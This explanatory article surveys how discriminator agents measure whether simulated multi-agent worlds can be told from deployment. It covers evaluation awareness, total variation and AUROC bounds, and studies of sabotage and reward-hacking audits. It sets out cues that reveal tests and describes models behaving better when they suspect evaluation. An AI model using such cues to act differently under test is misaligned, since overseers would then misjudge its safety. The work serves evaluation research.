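# Discriminator agents: measuring whether a shared simulated world can be told from deployment

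## A shared simulated world and the models asked to recognise it

A discriminator agent is an AI model asked or trained to say whether a record of another agent's activity comes from a simulation or from real use. Researchers use discriminators to measure how realistic a simulation is. They run agents in the simulation, show the discriminator the resulting records alongside records from real use, and count how often it classifies them correctly. If it does no better than chance, that is some evidence that the simulation resembles real use, at least to that discriminator and on those records.

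An agent here is a language model that can use tools to send a message, edit a file or run a command, then read the result and choose its next step. Most published measurements of realism concern one agent working alone. Measuring realism is more complicated when several agents share a simulated world, because each sees only part of it and any of them can change it for the others.

### Why developers test agents in simulated worlds

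*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model used as a research assistant at a leading AI company would sabotage safety research if it got the chance. Looking for this at a real laboratory would put real research at risk. So the team, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), simulated a coding assistant inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

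There are also practical reasons to use a simulation. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* that the original system may be out of reach or too costly to copy. Company records are private and expensive. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) mention in *MiniCorp* that Google won a bankruptcy auction with a $10 million offer for Spirit Airlines' internal emails, chat messages, calendars and operational records. An archive also holds only the one course of events that actually happened, whereas in a simulation a researcher can go back to a saved point and let the agents decide differently.

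Several simulated workplaces now exist. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes and builds on TheAgentCompany, a made-up software firm with working chat, project-management, file-sharing and code-hosting services, where language models play the colleagues. MiniCorp is an e-commerce company that several agents run together, in different roles and with access to different information.

Safety tests in a shared simulated world rely on the assumption that agents behave there roughly as they would in deployment, where the users, tools and consequences are real.

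### Evaluation awareness

The assumption is doubtful if the agents can recognise a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) credits the term to a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an example that predates the term, in which Claude 3 Opus remarked, unprompted, during a 2024 information-retrieval exercise that this might be a test.

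If a model acts more carefully when it thinks it is being tested, its test results describe only its behaviour in tests, and more tests of the same kind will not help. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that developers would then be likely to overestimate safety. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and the surroundings for another model, the target. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator has already declined to assess one frontier model's alignment, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

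The harder it is for a model to tell tests from deployment, the less able it is to fake good behaviour only in tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) give this as the reason for measuring distinguishability in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as before, so realism measurements check a precondition for faking but do not measure how much behaviour shifts.

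Evaluation awareness is "verbalised" when a model says, unasked, in its answer or its written reasoning, that it may be in a test, and "prompted" when a researcher asks the model outright. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK institute for two successive Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A researcher who counted only the remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

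In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat the verbalised rate as a lower bound on awareness and the prompted rate as probably nearer an upper bound. Their caution about the prompted rate seems right, because the question puts the idea of a test into the model's context. A correct answer therefore does not establish that the model had noticed anything while it was working.

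Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cue that can give a test away. Task-driven cues lie in what the agent has to do, such as help shut down a rival model, while environment-driven cues lie in how the surroundings behave, such as a tool returning an obviously fake reply. Developers can in principle remove environment-driven cues by building better surroundings, but the suspicious task is often what they want to test. Task-driven suspicion may undermine a test less than it appears to, though. If the same tasks turn up in deployment in the same proportions, they will presumably arouse the same suspicion there, and the test will still represent deployment.

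### Two ways to build a shared world

A shared simulated world is an environment whose state several agents read and change during the same run. The state is whatever has to persist between actions, such as files, calendar meetings and sent messages.

One way to build such a world is to have a server hold its state. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *MICROVERSE* for 25 agents who live on a 50-by-50 grid and need water to survive. The server keeps the map, the clock and the rules, and makes no decisions for the agents. At each tick, an agent requests an observation limited to the cells within two steps of it, calls its language model and returns one action, such as moving, trading or talking. If an agent misses the deadline, the server records its action as a wait. The server then resolves all the actions together and stores the result. The same actions and random seed produce the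 same results, so researchers can replay a run.

A simulated office works in much the same way, with database rows in place of grid cells. The agents share one calendar, so when one of them moves a meeting, every agent that opens the calendar afterwards sees the change.

The alternative is to let a language model make up the world as it goes, which is how Petri works by default. If the target asks for the contents of a folder, the auditor writes a plausible listing, though no folder exists. This takes little work to set up and can cover almost any situation a researcher can describe in a paragraph. The weak point is memory. Long and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file called report.txt. The deletion may produce no output, but if the agent tries to read the file many turns later, the simulator has to return an error. A model that merely continues the conversation can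 easily produce the file's contents instead.

Their remedy is a compromise between the two designs. A language model proposes both the reply and the lasting changes to the state, and ordinary software checks the proposal before committing it. They built this for one task agent at a time. With several agents, the simulating model has more to do, since it must track what each agent did and show each only what that agent may see. A mistake can give two agents contradictory accounts of the same event, even when each account looks fine on its own.

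A server does not guarantee realism either. It keeps the calendar consistent, but something still has to write the emails, meeting notes and small talk. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated organisation, access lists control who can open what in mail, chat, calendar and files, while a language model writes the documents. A simulated company can also lack a history. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticises TheAgentCompany for creating or resetting the environment for each task, so that the tasks do not share one company state, and for lacking the past operations and differing employee views of a real firm. An agent that looks for last year's correspondence and finds none has some evidence that it is in a simulation.

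### A company with four agents

A simulated company might have one agent that deals with clients, one that plans projects, one that writes code and one that keeps the accounts. The four share a chat channel, a calendar and a task board. A real company might use four such agents in the same arrangement and keep the logs. The people who built the simulation would want to know whether anyone could tell its records from the real ones.

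On a Tuesday morning, the client agent moves a call from ten o'clock to two and says so in the channel. The planning agent reads the message a few minutes later and pushes back a card on the task board. The coding agent does not look at the channel until noon, so it sees the new due date before the reason for it. The accounts agent does not open the board that day.

An agent's view consists of the messages and tool results it sees, along with their timestamps. All four agents have access to everything in the office, but their views differ because they look at different things at different times. A trace is the record of one agent's view and actions over a run, and the joint trace is all four traces from the same run. The joint trace contains information that no single trace does, such as whether the card moved before or after the message that explains it.

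Researchers compare the simulated traces with a reference set of deployment traces, which here would be the real company's logs. A discriminator receives material from either source, such as a single trace or a joint trace, and classifies it as simulated or real. The discriminator may be a separate model or, as in the experiments of Ahlqvist and colleagues, another instance of the model that works in the simulation. In the latter case, its score also measures prompted evaluation awareness.

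The results depend on the reference set, and good reference sets are hard to get. Kissane and colleagues compared their simulated coding sessions with 25 sessions from the first author's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and with a mixed set of 30 transcripts. They warn that their results depend heavily on such choices. Souly and colleagues used Claude Code logs from inside their institute. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used a public dataset of real coding sessions. These are all records of a single assistant and its user. Zeng and colleagues find that even ordinary company records are scarce. Logs from a firm whose agents also work with one another are likely to be scarcer still, which is why the four-agent company remains a thought experiment for now.

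### What a discriminator is easily confused with

A consistency checker looks for contradictions and rule violations inside the simulation, and it needs no real data. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes one. Its environments contain a simulated user who edits files alongside the agent, and before release a "rule audit" checks each environment for missing fields, wrong permissions, faulty scheduled edits and leaked answers. Such checks are useful, but a world can pass all of them and still look unlike any real office. Real offices also contain inconsistencies, such as double bookings and colleagues who misremember what they agreed. Only a comparison with deployment traces can show whether a simulated company has too many contradictions or too few.

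A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* applied probes to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, and found that they could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and that they classified existing deception tests as tests. Unlike a discriminator, which gives a verdict after reading a transcript, a probe needs access to the activations of the model under study, and it can detect a distinction that the model may never act on or mention.

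Heidari and colleagues trained probes to tell from the internal activations of six open models whether a prompt was a test. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 in every model. AUROC here is the chance that the probe rates a random evaluation prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the probe's score for a prompt had almost no relation to whether the model then mentioned a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model and layer.

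Donnelly and colleagues tested probes more strictly. They trained a model to put a section sign in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its written reasoning. None of the ten probes they tried reliably predicted the sign. So a probe that separates two sets of prompts does not necessarily detect whether the model has recognised a particular prompt as an evaluation.

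The last of these related measures is a count of how often agents say they suspect a test. It is easy to collect because it needs only the transcripts and a model to scan them, but real work can also trigger such remarks. Lim and Neo scanned 900 simulated continuations of real coding sessions and found five in which the agent was unsure whether it was in a test. The same scan flagged one of 100 unaltered real sessions. A count from the four-agent company would therefore mean little until someone ran the same scan on the real company's logs. Even then, it would miss agents that suspected a test but didn't say so, whereas a discriminator is asked directly and must answer.

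### Where the idea comes from

Discriminator agents descend from the imitation game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing imagined an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, and then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The judge's success rate stands in for a question that is hard to settle directly. Researchers still run similar tests. In *PersonaForge* (2026), human annotators who read transcripts of real and simulated users told them apart 51.6% of the time, which is about chance. Statisticians developed a similar method to find out whether two samples come from the same distribution. They label the samples, train a classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest. If it does significantly better than chance, the distributions differ. Jerome Friedman proposed a test along these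 lines in 2003, and David Lopez-Paz and Maxime Oquab applied the idea to modern neural networks in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2017). *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) popularised the word "discriminator". In it, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks against each other, a generator that produced artificial samples and a discriminator that estimated whether a given sample was real. The discriminator's estimates also served as a training signal for the generator, which learned to produce samples that were harder to tell from real ones.

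## What it means for two worlds to be indistinguishable

A classifier test compares two probability distributions, and a simulated world can be compared with deployment in the same way. If the four-agent company runs many times, the client agent leaves a different trace each time, because the days differ and language models choose their words partly at random. Let Q be the distribution over traces from the simulation, and P the distribution from deployment. In the strictest sense, the two worlds are indistinguishable if P and Q are the same.

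Indistinguishability requires more than plausible traces. If every colleague in a simulation answers within a minute, each trace might be plausible, but the simulation would still differ from an office where half the colleagues take until the afternoon.

### Total variation and the best possible discriminator

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of traces:

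TV = max over sets A of [Q(A) − P(A)] = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible traces x. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no trace could come from both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulated and real traces differ only in how a colleague responds when the client agent moves the call.

| Colleague's response | Deployment (P) | Simulation (Q) | Q − P |
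|---|---|---|---|
| Replies at once | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Replies late | 30% | 25% | −5 points |
| Never replies | 20% | 5% | −15 points |

The absolute differences add up to 40 points, and half of that gives a TV of 0.20. The formula halves the sum because both columns total 100%, so the 20 points by which the simulation is higher in some rows are counted again as the 20 points by which it is lower in others.

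A discriminator that answers "simulated" or "real" in effect selects the set of traces it calls simulated. Its advantage is Q's probability for that set minus P's, so it cannot exceed TV. The best possible discriminator reaches TV by calling a trace simulated exactly when the simulation is more likely than deployment to produce it. In this example, it flags every trace with an immediate reply, catching 70% of simulated traces and wrongly flagging 50% of real ones, for an advantage of 0.20. If it also flagged late replies, its advantage would fall to 0.15.

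On a balanced set, half simulated and half real, this discriminator is right 60% of the time, the average of 70% and 50%. In general, the best accuracy on balanced data is (1 + TV)/2. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) state the same result as an error rate of ½ − TV/2 in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*. Accuracy is misleading when the set is unbalanced. If nine traces in ten are real, a discriminator that calls everything real is right 90% of the time but has an advantage of 0. Advantage, which statisticians call the Youden index, uses only the shares within each class. It does not depend on the base rate, as Baranovski (2026) notes in *One Curve, Different Weights*.

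P and Q cover the tasks as well as the surroundings. To separate the tasks from the surroundings, Souly and colleagues had a language model summarise each real coding session as a task, then ran those tasks in their simulation. With the tasks matched, the best model they tried picked out the simulated session in 62% of pairs. When they ran the same simulation with tasks that offered a chance to sabotage research, every model rated the simulated sessions as more test-like than the real ones. The new tasks had changed Q even though the simulating software was the same. A value of TV therefore applies to a particular combination of simulation, tasks and reference set.

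### What a failed discriminator proves

Researchers can't compute TV for office traces because they don't know the probability of each possible trace in either world. They can only run discriminators on samples. Since no discriminator's advantage exceeds TV, any advantage they measure is a lower bound on TV, apart from sampling error. Tao and colleagues use this bound to audit synthetic data. If a classifier has error rate R on balanced data, TV is at least 1 − 2R, so an error rate of 30% means TV is at least 0.40.

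A discriminator's advantage bounds TV only from below. An advantage of 0.40 shows that the two worlds differ, but an advantage of 0 leaves TV anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the simulated chat server stamps every message on the exact second, while the real one always records a fraction of a second. TV is then 1, because a single timestamp identifies the world, but a discriminator that ignores timestamps could still score at chance. That score would show only that this discriminator, with its prompt and on those samples, failed to tell the worlds apart, and another may succeed.

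Tao and colleagues suggest that if no classifier yields a large lower bound, one can consider the synthetic data similar to the real data. That seems a reasonable inductive argument, but its strength depends on the range of classifiers tried. Their guarantees are for data from known families, such as Gaussian distributions, where they can work out the form of the best classifier. Nobody knows that form for a month of office chat. They also show that, in the Gaussian case, the estimate of TV converges more slowly the closer the distributions are. If the same holds for traces, TV will be harder to estimate for good simulations than for bad ones.

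Souly and colleagues report that most of their models did worse than chance on the matched tasks. A true accuracy of 40% is as much evidence of a difference as one of 60%, because reversing the discriminator's answers would make it right 60% of the time. However, a score slightly below 50% on a modest sample may be noise.

It is also more useful to measure how much the two distributions differ than to test only whether they differ, because no simulated company will match a real one exactly. In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) point out that two real-world distributions are seldom exactly the same, so a test that only rejects equality may tell a researcher little. They instead use a classifier's output to construct a lower bound on TV that holds with high probability.

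### Discriminators with limited resources

Cryptographers' definitions distinguish what is detectable in principle from what a feasible test can detect. Two families of distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has at most a negligible advantage in telling them apart. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, such as the length of a key. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial in that parameter.

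Two worlds can be almost as far apart as possible in total variation (TV) distance even though no feasible test can reliably distinguish them. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a seed of 128 random bits into a million bits that look random. It can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 strings of that length, so the TV distance between its output and truly random bits is almost 1. A test that tried every possible seed would tell them apart, but no computer could finish the search. If the generator is good, every feasible test does barely better than chance.

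We can do the same for simulated worlds by restricting the discriminators to a class and defining the class's advantage as the highest advantage of any member. The class might be one named model with one prompt, or every model on the market with an hour to write its own analysis code. Adding discriminators to the class can raise its advantage, up to the total variation distance (TV), but cannot lower it.

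The relevant class of discriminators depends on the purpose. For a safety test, it is arguably enough that the agents inside the simulation cannot tell it from deployment, even if a forensic analyst could. But such a result applies only to those agents. A stronger model widens the class, so the advantage may rise even if the simulation stays the same.

Cryptographers can often show that any efficient algorithm that breaks a scheme, including one nobody has written yet, would also solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. No comparable argument exists for a simulated office, so in practice a claim that it is indistinguishable from deployment covers only the discriminators that someone has run.

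The hybrid argument, a technique from cryptographic proofs, might be useful to people who build simulations. They would start with the real company and replace one component at a time, first the chat channel, then the calendar, then the task board. For any fixed discriminator, the advantage between the real company and the full simulation equals the sum of its advantages across the three steps. If the total is 0.30, at least one replacement must account for 0.10 or more, and the builders know to examine that component first. This use is a proposal, and it requires a company willing to work with some of its components simulated.

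### From advantage to AUROC

Many discriminators give a score, such as an estimated probability that the trace is simulated, instead of a verdict. To get verdicts, a researcher chooses a threshold and calls every trace that scores above it simulated. Each threshold has a true positive rate, the share of simulated traces it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of real traces it flags. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. If a discriminator guesses at random, its expected curve is the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Advantage at a given threshold is the height of the curve above the diagonal.

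The best possible score is the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x), or anything that ranks traces in the same order. The Neyman-Pearson lemma guarantees that this score has the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate, as Liu (2021) explains in *Estimating the Arc Length of the Optimal ROC Curve*. In the example of the moved call, the ratios are 1.4 for an immediate reply, 0.83 for a late one and 0.25 for none, and the score's AUROC is about 0.62.

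TV does not fix AUROC, but it confines it. For the best discriminator,

(1 + TV)/2 ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2.

The lower limit holds because the best ROC curve is concave and has a point at height TV above the diagonal. The region between the curve and the diagonal therefore contains the triangle formed by that point and the diagonal's two ends, which has area TV/2. The upper limit holds because the curve never rises more than TV above the diagonal or exceeds 1.

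When TV is 0.10, the limits on AUROC are 0.55 and 0.595, and a different simulation reaches each. In the first, the only cue is weak, because colleagues reply at once in 55% of simulated traces and 45% of real ones, and AUROC is 0.55. In the second, a tenth of the simulated traces contain something that never happens in deployment, a tenth of the real traces contain something that never happens in the simulation, and the rest are alike. The discriminator has to guess only when neither trace in a pair contains such a giveaway, which happens 81% of the time. Half of its guesses are right, so AUROC is 0.19 + 0.81/2 = 0.595.

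The likelihood-ratio detector always reaches TV at its best threshold, but the weak cue shows that the area under its ROC curve can stay well below the upper limit. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) therefore goes too far in presenting that limit as one the detector always reaches.

These limits can also be used to interpret experiments in which a judge sees one simulated and one real trace and must say which is which. The best judge picks the trace with the higher likelihood ratio, so its accuracy over pairs equals the best AUROC, not the best accuracy on single traces. An accuracy of a over pairs therefore implies a TV of at least 1 − √(2(1 − a)).

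The 62% that Souly and colleagues report is accuracy on pairs, so at face value it implies a TV of at least 0.13. Treating it as accuracy on single traces would wrongly give a lower bound of 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24. The realism win rate is the judge's error rate over pairs, so a win rate of w implies a TV of at least 1 − √(2w). Ahlqvist and colleagues found that ordinary Petri audits won 10% of pairings against real chatbot conversations when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both target and judge. Sampling error aside, that implies a TV of at least 0.55, although some of the difference presumably comes from the tasks, since few real users ask for what an auditor asks for.

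### Evidence over many runs

A difference that is hard to see in one run may be obvious over many. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a social media account, where one post may not reveal whether a person or a program wrote it, but the account's hundreds of posts together may. If the runs are independent and TV for one run is even slightly above 0, TV for n runs approaches 1 as n grows.

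If the total variation distance (TV) for one run is t, then TV over n independent runs is at most 1 − (1 − t)^n. *PacGAN* (2017), which improved the training of generative networks by showing the discriminator several samples at once, proves this bound and shows that some distributions reach it. An advantage of 0.10 on one run therefore allows an advantage of up to 0.65 on ten, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35.

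How close a discriminator can get to the ceiling depends on the kind of difference between the worlds. Suppose a simulated run has a one in ten chance of containing an impossible event, such as an email from a colleague who left the company years ago, and otherwise matches deployment. The chance that at least one of ten runs contains such an event is 65%, so a discriminator that looks for these events reaches the ceiling exactly. With the weak cue of 55% against 45%, the best discriminator counts immediate replies and calls the batch simulated if there are six or more. Its advantage over ten runs is about 0.24.

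Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of runs a discriminator needs on the order of 1/TV², which fits the weak cue. If TV is 0.01, that is on the order of ten thousand runs. For the impossible event, the number scales as 1/TV, so a few hundred runs are enough. Builders who want a simulation to stay indistinguishable over many runs should therefore remove rare but unmistakable errors first, even if those errors help a discriminator no more than weak cues do in a single run.

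The meaning of "indistinguishable" therefore depends on the number of runs available as evidence. An agent that starts each run with an empty memory has only one run as evidence. An agent that keeps notes between runs, or a discriminator that receives a whole batch, has more.

The ceiling applies only to independent runs. Ten consecutive days in the same company are not independent, since a meeting on Tuesday shapes the work on Wednesday. Several views of one run are not independent either. The client agent and the planning agent see the same call move, so their traces depend on each other. If both traces contain only the same information, the second adds nothing. But the views can also contradict one another even when each matches deployment perfectly on its own. The formula would then give 0 for any number of views, although the joint trace distinguishes the simulation from deployment.

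### Any test, this model when asked, this model unasked

Discussions of realism often conflate three questions: whether any test could tell the simulation from deployment, whether a particular model can tell when asked, and whether that model notices the difference during its work without being asked.

The total variation distance (TV) between simulated and real traces measures how well the best possible test could tell them apart. The advantage of a model that is given a trace and asked whether it is simulated measures how well that model can tell. A model may also notice a simulation without being asked, and we can measure this on the same scale by treating its unprompted remarks about being tested as verdicts. Its advantage is then the rate of such remarks in simulated runs minus the rate in real runs. Like any other advantage, this cannot exceed TV.

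Total variation distance (TV) therefore limits the other two measures, but either of those two can be larger than the other. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 remarked on tests less often than Opus 4.5 but recognised them more often when asked.

The form of the question also matters. Souly and colleagues had the model compare two finished transcripts side by side. They also loaded a finished transcript into the model's context as its own past and asked whether it had been in an evaluation. An agent at work has less to go on than the model did in either setup. It has no real trace to compare with its own, and it must form any suspicion before the run ends if the suspicion is to affect what it does. But unlike a discriminator that reads a finished trace, it can investigate, for instance by asking a colleague an odd question and seeing how they reply.

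### Replayed logs and an unbelievable office

Suppose the builders of the four-agent company obtain a month of real logs and replay them exactly. The resulting traces have the same distribution as the logs, so TV is 0 and no discriminator can beat chance. The simulation is also useless as a test, because no agent makes a decision in it. Once a live agent takes part, it may move the call to three o'clock where the logged agent chose two, but the logged colleague will still answer "see you at two".

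The definition therefore requires P and Q to be the distributions of traces that the same agent produces when it acts freely in each world. TV then depends on the agent. A replay may be indistinguishable from deployment for an agent that does what the original did, but immediately detectable by one that looks for gaps in the replay.

Lim and Neo generate continuations of real coding sessions, an approach between replay and full simulation. A judge compares each continuation, and the original session, with real sessions from a held-out set. Some real sessions can look more realistic than others, so Lim and Neo mainly look at the gap between the original's win rate and the continuation's. If both win 35% of their pairings, the continuation has lost no realism. The held-out set contains 20 benign sessions and 10 with misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone does not mark a transcript as an audit.

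A real workplace could be so odd that everyone who reads its logs calls them fake. The UK AI Security Institute may sometimes come close to this. Souly and colleagues mention a researcher there who asked Claude Code for help altering transcripts so that models under evaluation would report being in deployment. That was real work, but a reader could easily take it for a test.

If discriminators call every trace from a real workplace simulated, they will also call every trace from a faithful simulation of it simulated. Their advantage is then 100% minus 100%, or 0, so the simulation is indistinguishable from the workplace even though the discriminators find neither believable. A judge that sees only simulated traces measures believability, so it would wrongly reject this simulation.

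If the reference set comes from ordinary companies instead, the advantage is close to 1. It would be just as high for the odd workplace's own logs, which contain nothing simulated. The same problem arises in a milder form when the simulated company is ordinary. Suppose deployment is split equally among a hundred companies, each recognisable from its logs, and a simulation copies one of them perfectly. TV between the simulation and deployment as a whole is 0.99, because 99% of real traces come from the other 99 companies.

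*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) raises a related objection, that the theory of detecting AI-written text assumed human writing and machine writing each follow a single, known distribution. Deployment does not follow a single known distribution either. A high TV may mean that a simulation behaves unlike any real company, or only that it behaves like one company and not the rest. To tell which, a researcher has to compare the simulation with logs from the kind of company it is meant to represent, and measure how much real companies differ from one another.

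## A single model as discriminator

Nearly all published work uses a single model as the discriminator, and the advantage it achieves depends partly on how researchers put the question.

### Ways of putting the question

The simplest way is to show the judge a single transcript and ask for a verdict or a score. Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly a real user with a genuine task). This takes little compute, since each call needs only one transcript. But the ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the model sometimes rated real Claude Code sessions as tests with high confidence. So if a simulated session scores 2, the simulation may be poor, or the judge may give low scores to real sessions too.

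Rating real sessions as well solves part of this problem, because advantage subtracts the false alarms, but the ratings still bunch together. When most traces receive one of a few values, an improvement to the simulation may not show until it is large enough to move the judge's rating from one end of the scale to the other.

Researchers can get a finer score when they can see the probabilities a model gives to its next word. Ahlqvist and colleagues told the judge to answer only "A" for audit or "D" for deployment, and used the probabilities of the two letters to calculate how likely it considered deployment. If a developer hides those probabilities, the judge can write its own estimate.

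Asking for one score at a time also seems to help. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared several models' scores for verbalised evaluation awareness with an annotator's ratings of 65 transcripts. Claude Opus 5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the annotator's ratings when it scored only that quality, and 0.76 when it scored about forty qualities in one call. The choice of model mattered far more, as GPT-5.4 reached only 0.25 even when it scored one quality at a time.

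The alternative is to show the judge one trace from each source and ask which is more likely to be the test. A judge that tends to rate every trace as a test must still pick one, so that tendency cancels out and no threshold is needed. Souly and colleagues chose the wording of each question at random from eight versions, and shuffled the order of the transcripts because a judge may favour a transcript for its position. Kissane and colleagues found that these comparisons gave results that varied more smoothly across transcripts than the 0-to-10 ratings did.

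The judge can use any difference between the two traces to tell them apart, and that difference may have nothing to do with the simulation. If the real sessions are all mundane and the simulated ones all dramatic, the judge can succeed by picking the dramatic one. Its comparisons can also be inconsistent. Ahlqvist and colleagues found cases in which one transcript beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Win rates therefore do not always give a consistent ranking of simulations by realism.

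If the real-versus-real control pairs every real trace with every other, the average win rate is exactly 50% whatever the judge does, because each pair has one winner. The control is informative only if researchers break the results down by kind of trace, to see which real traces the judge tends to mistake for tests.

Kissane and colleagues also tried asking the judge to find one audit among many real transcripts, but gave this up. Several long agent sessions could overflow the model's context, and the judge could succeed just by picking the odd one out. In one trial, the real transcripts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the judge wrote that the audit was much longer than the others. Length distinguished the audit from those chats, but it doesn't reliably identify tests, since many are short and many real conversations are long.

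Researchers can also ask the agent itself the question after its run, which comes closest to measuring what an agent could work out on its own. Joe Needham and colleagues used this format in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Souly and colleagues reused their wording when they showed models finished transcripts as if they were the models' own past runs.

In the institute's version, the real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated sessions each model judged were its own. Opus 4.1 therefore saw another model's work presented as its own whenever the session was real, and it might have used that as a cue. A check by Kissane and colleagues suggests the effect is small, at least in pairwise comparisons. Their judges detected audits about equally well whether the work in them came from Sonnet 4.5 or from DeepSeek v3.2, another developer's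 model.

Finally, instead of asking a model a question, researchers can train a classifier on measured features, such as the delay before each reply or the length of each message. This requires no assumptions about what a test looks like, because the classifier learns whatever separates simulated transcripts from real ones. But it needs many labelled examples, and most experiments on language agents have had only 20 to 50 real transcripts. A language model can judge from a handful because it has already learned about software projects, offices and tests in training, though it may well miss a regularity in the timestamps that a classifier would easily find.

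### Separating the task from the surroundings

Souly and colleagues asked both the pairwise question and the question after the run. They tested four models for research sabotage: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Only the three Claude models served as discriminators.

The team had noticed that Petri, without further guidance, could produce suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake tool results and users who did not behave like real ones. They therefore intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and used what they learned to imitate its tools, request patterns and context management. Sonnet 4.5 still made up the user's messages and, with no real computer behind the tools, the result of every command.

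The sabotage tests could not show whether this had worked, because a judge might recognise them from the task alone. In each one, the agent had to help change, improve or monitor an AI model, sometimes itself, and had an opportunity to do the work badly on purpose. Such a strong cue from the task could hide any improvement in the cues from the environment.

The matched-task design separates the two kinds of cue. It covers three of the four possible combinations of task and surroundings.

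| | Real surroundings | Simulated surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding tasks | Logs of Claude Code use inside the institute | The same tasks, summarised and run again |
| Opportunities for sabotage | No data | The safety test itself |

The two sets in the top row differ mainly in their surroundings, and the best discriminator, the pre-release Opus 4.5, scored only 62% on them. Similarly, when asked after the run, the models called the real and simulated sessions evaluations at about the same rate.

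The safety test remained recognisable, probably mostly because of its task. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than the one in the real log.

One cell of the design is empty because the institute had no logs of a deployed assistant with a real opportunity to sabotage safety research. This leaves some doubt, since the simulated surroundings might be convincing in everyday work but less so when the stakes rise. For instance, the simulating model might write ordinary error messages well but internal research memos badly. The design would then count a cue from the environment as a cue from the task.

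Comparisons within the simulation support the original reading because they vary the task and keep the software fixed. The models mentioned testing less often in general research tasks than in safety-related ones. The pre-release Opus 4.5 was less sure that it was really working inside Anthropic when the research could lead to its replacement.

Better surroundings still made the sabotage tests seem less test-like. Sonnet 4.5 judged the institute's version less test-like than ordinary Petri's in 74% of comparisons. A simulation can therefore become more realistic while the judge still recognises it as a simulation, and measuring only whether the judge was right would miss the improvement.

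### Realism win rate

Kissane and colleagues turned the pairwise question into a score for individual audits. They paired each audit transcript with every transcript in a reference set and counted how often the judge ranked the audit as more realistic. They averaged these scores over many audits to get a realism win rate for the simulation. Their main judge was Sonnet 4.5 with written reasoning turned on.

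They applied this to tests for reward hacking, which here meant making a failing software test pass by tampering with it instead of fixing the code. They ran ten audits in each of five scenarios. Each scenario contained a real bug and a test that no fix could satisfy, and the simulated user asked the agent to leave the tests alone. Audits by ordinary Petri won 4.6% of their pairs against the first author's own Claude Code sessions.

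The researchers then gave the auditor an indexed library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The win rate rose to 32.8%. Ignoring sampling error, the judge's success rate implies, by the formula for pairs, a TV of at least 0.70 before the change and at least 0.19 after it. The judge lost much of its ability to tell the sources apart, though TV itself may have fallen by less than these bounds did.

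The library suited the tests unusually well. For example, it included a real Matplotlib bug for the scenario about plotting code. With less relevant codebases, realism was only slightly lower, but the auditor was more likely to ignore them and invent its own.

The researchers had another model read the judge's reasoning for one scenario to find out how the judge had recognized the audits. With the library, the judge described audits as "too clean" much less often and mentioned unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a richer environment is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

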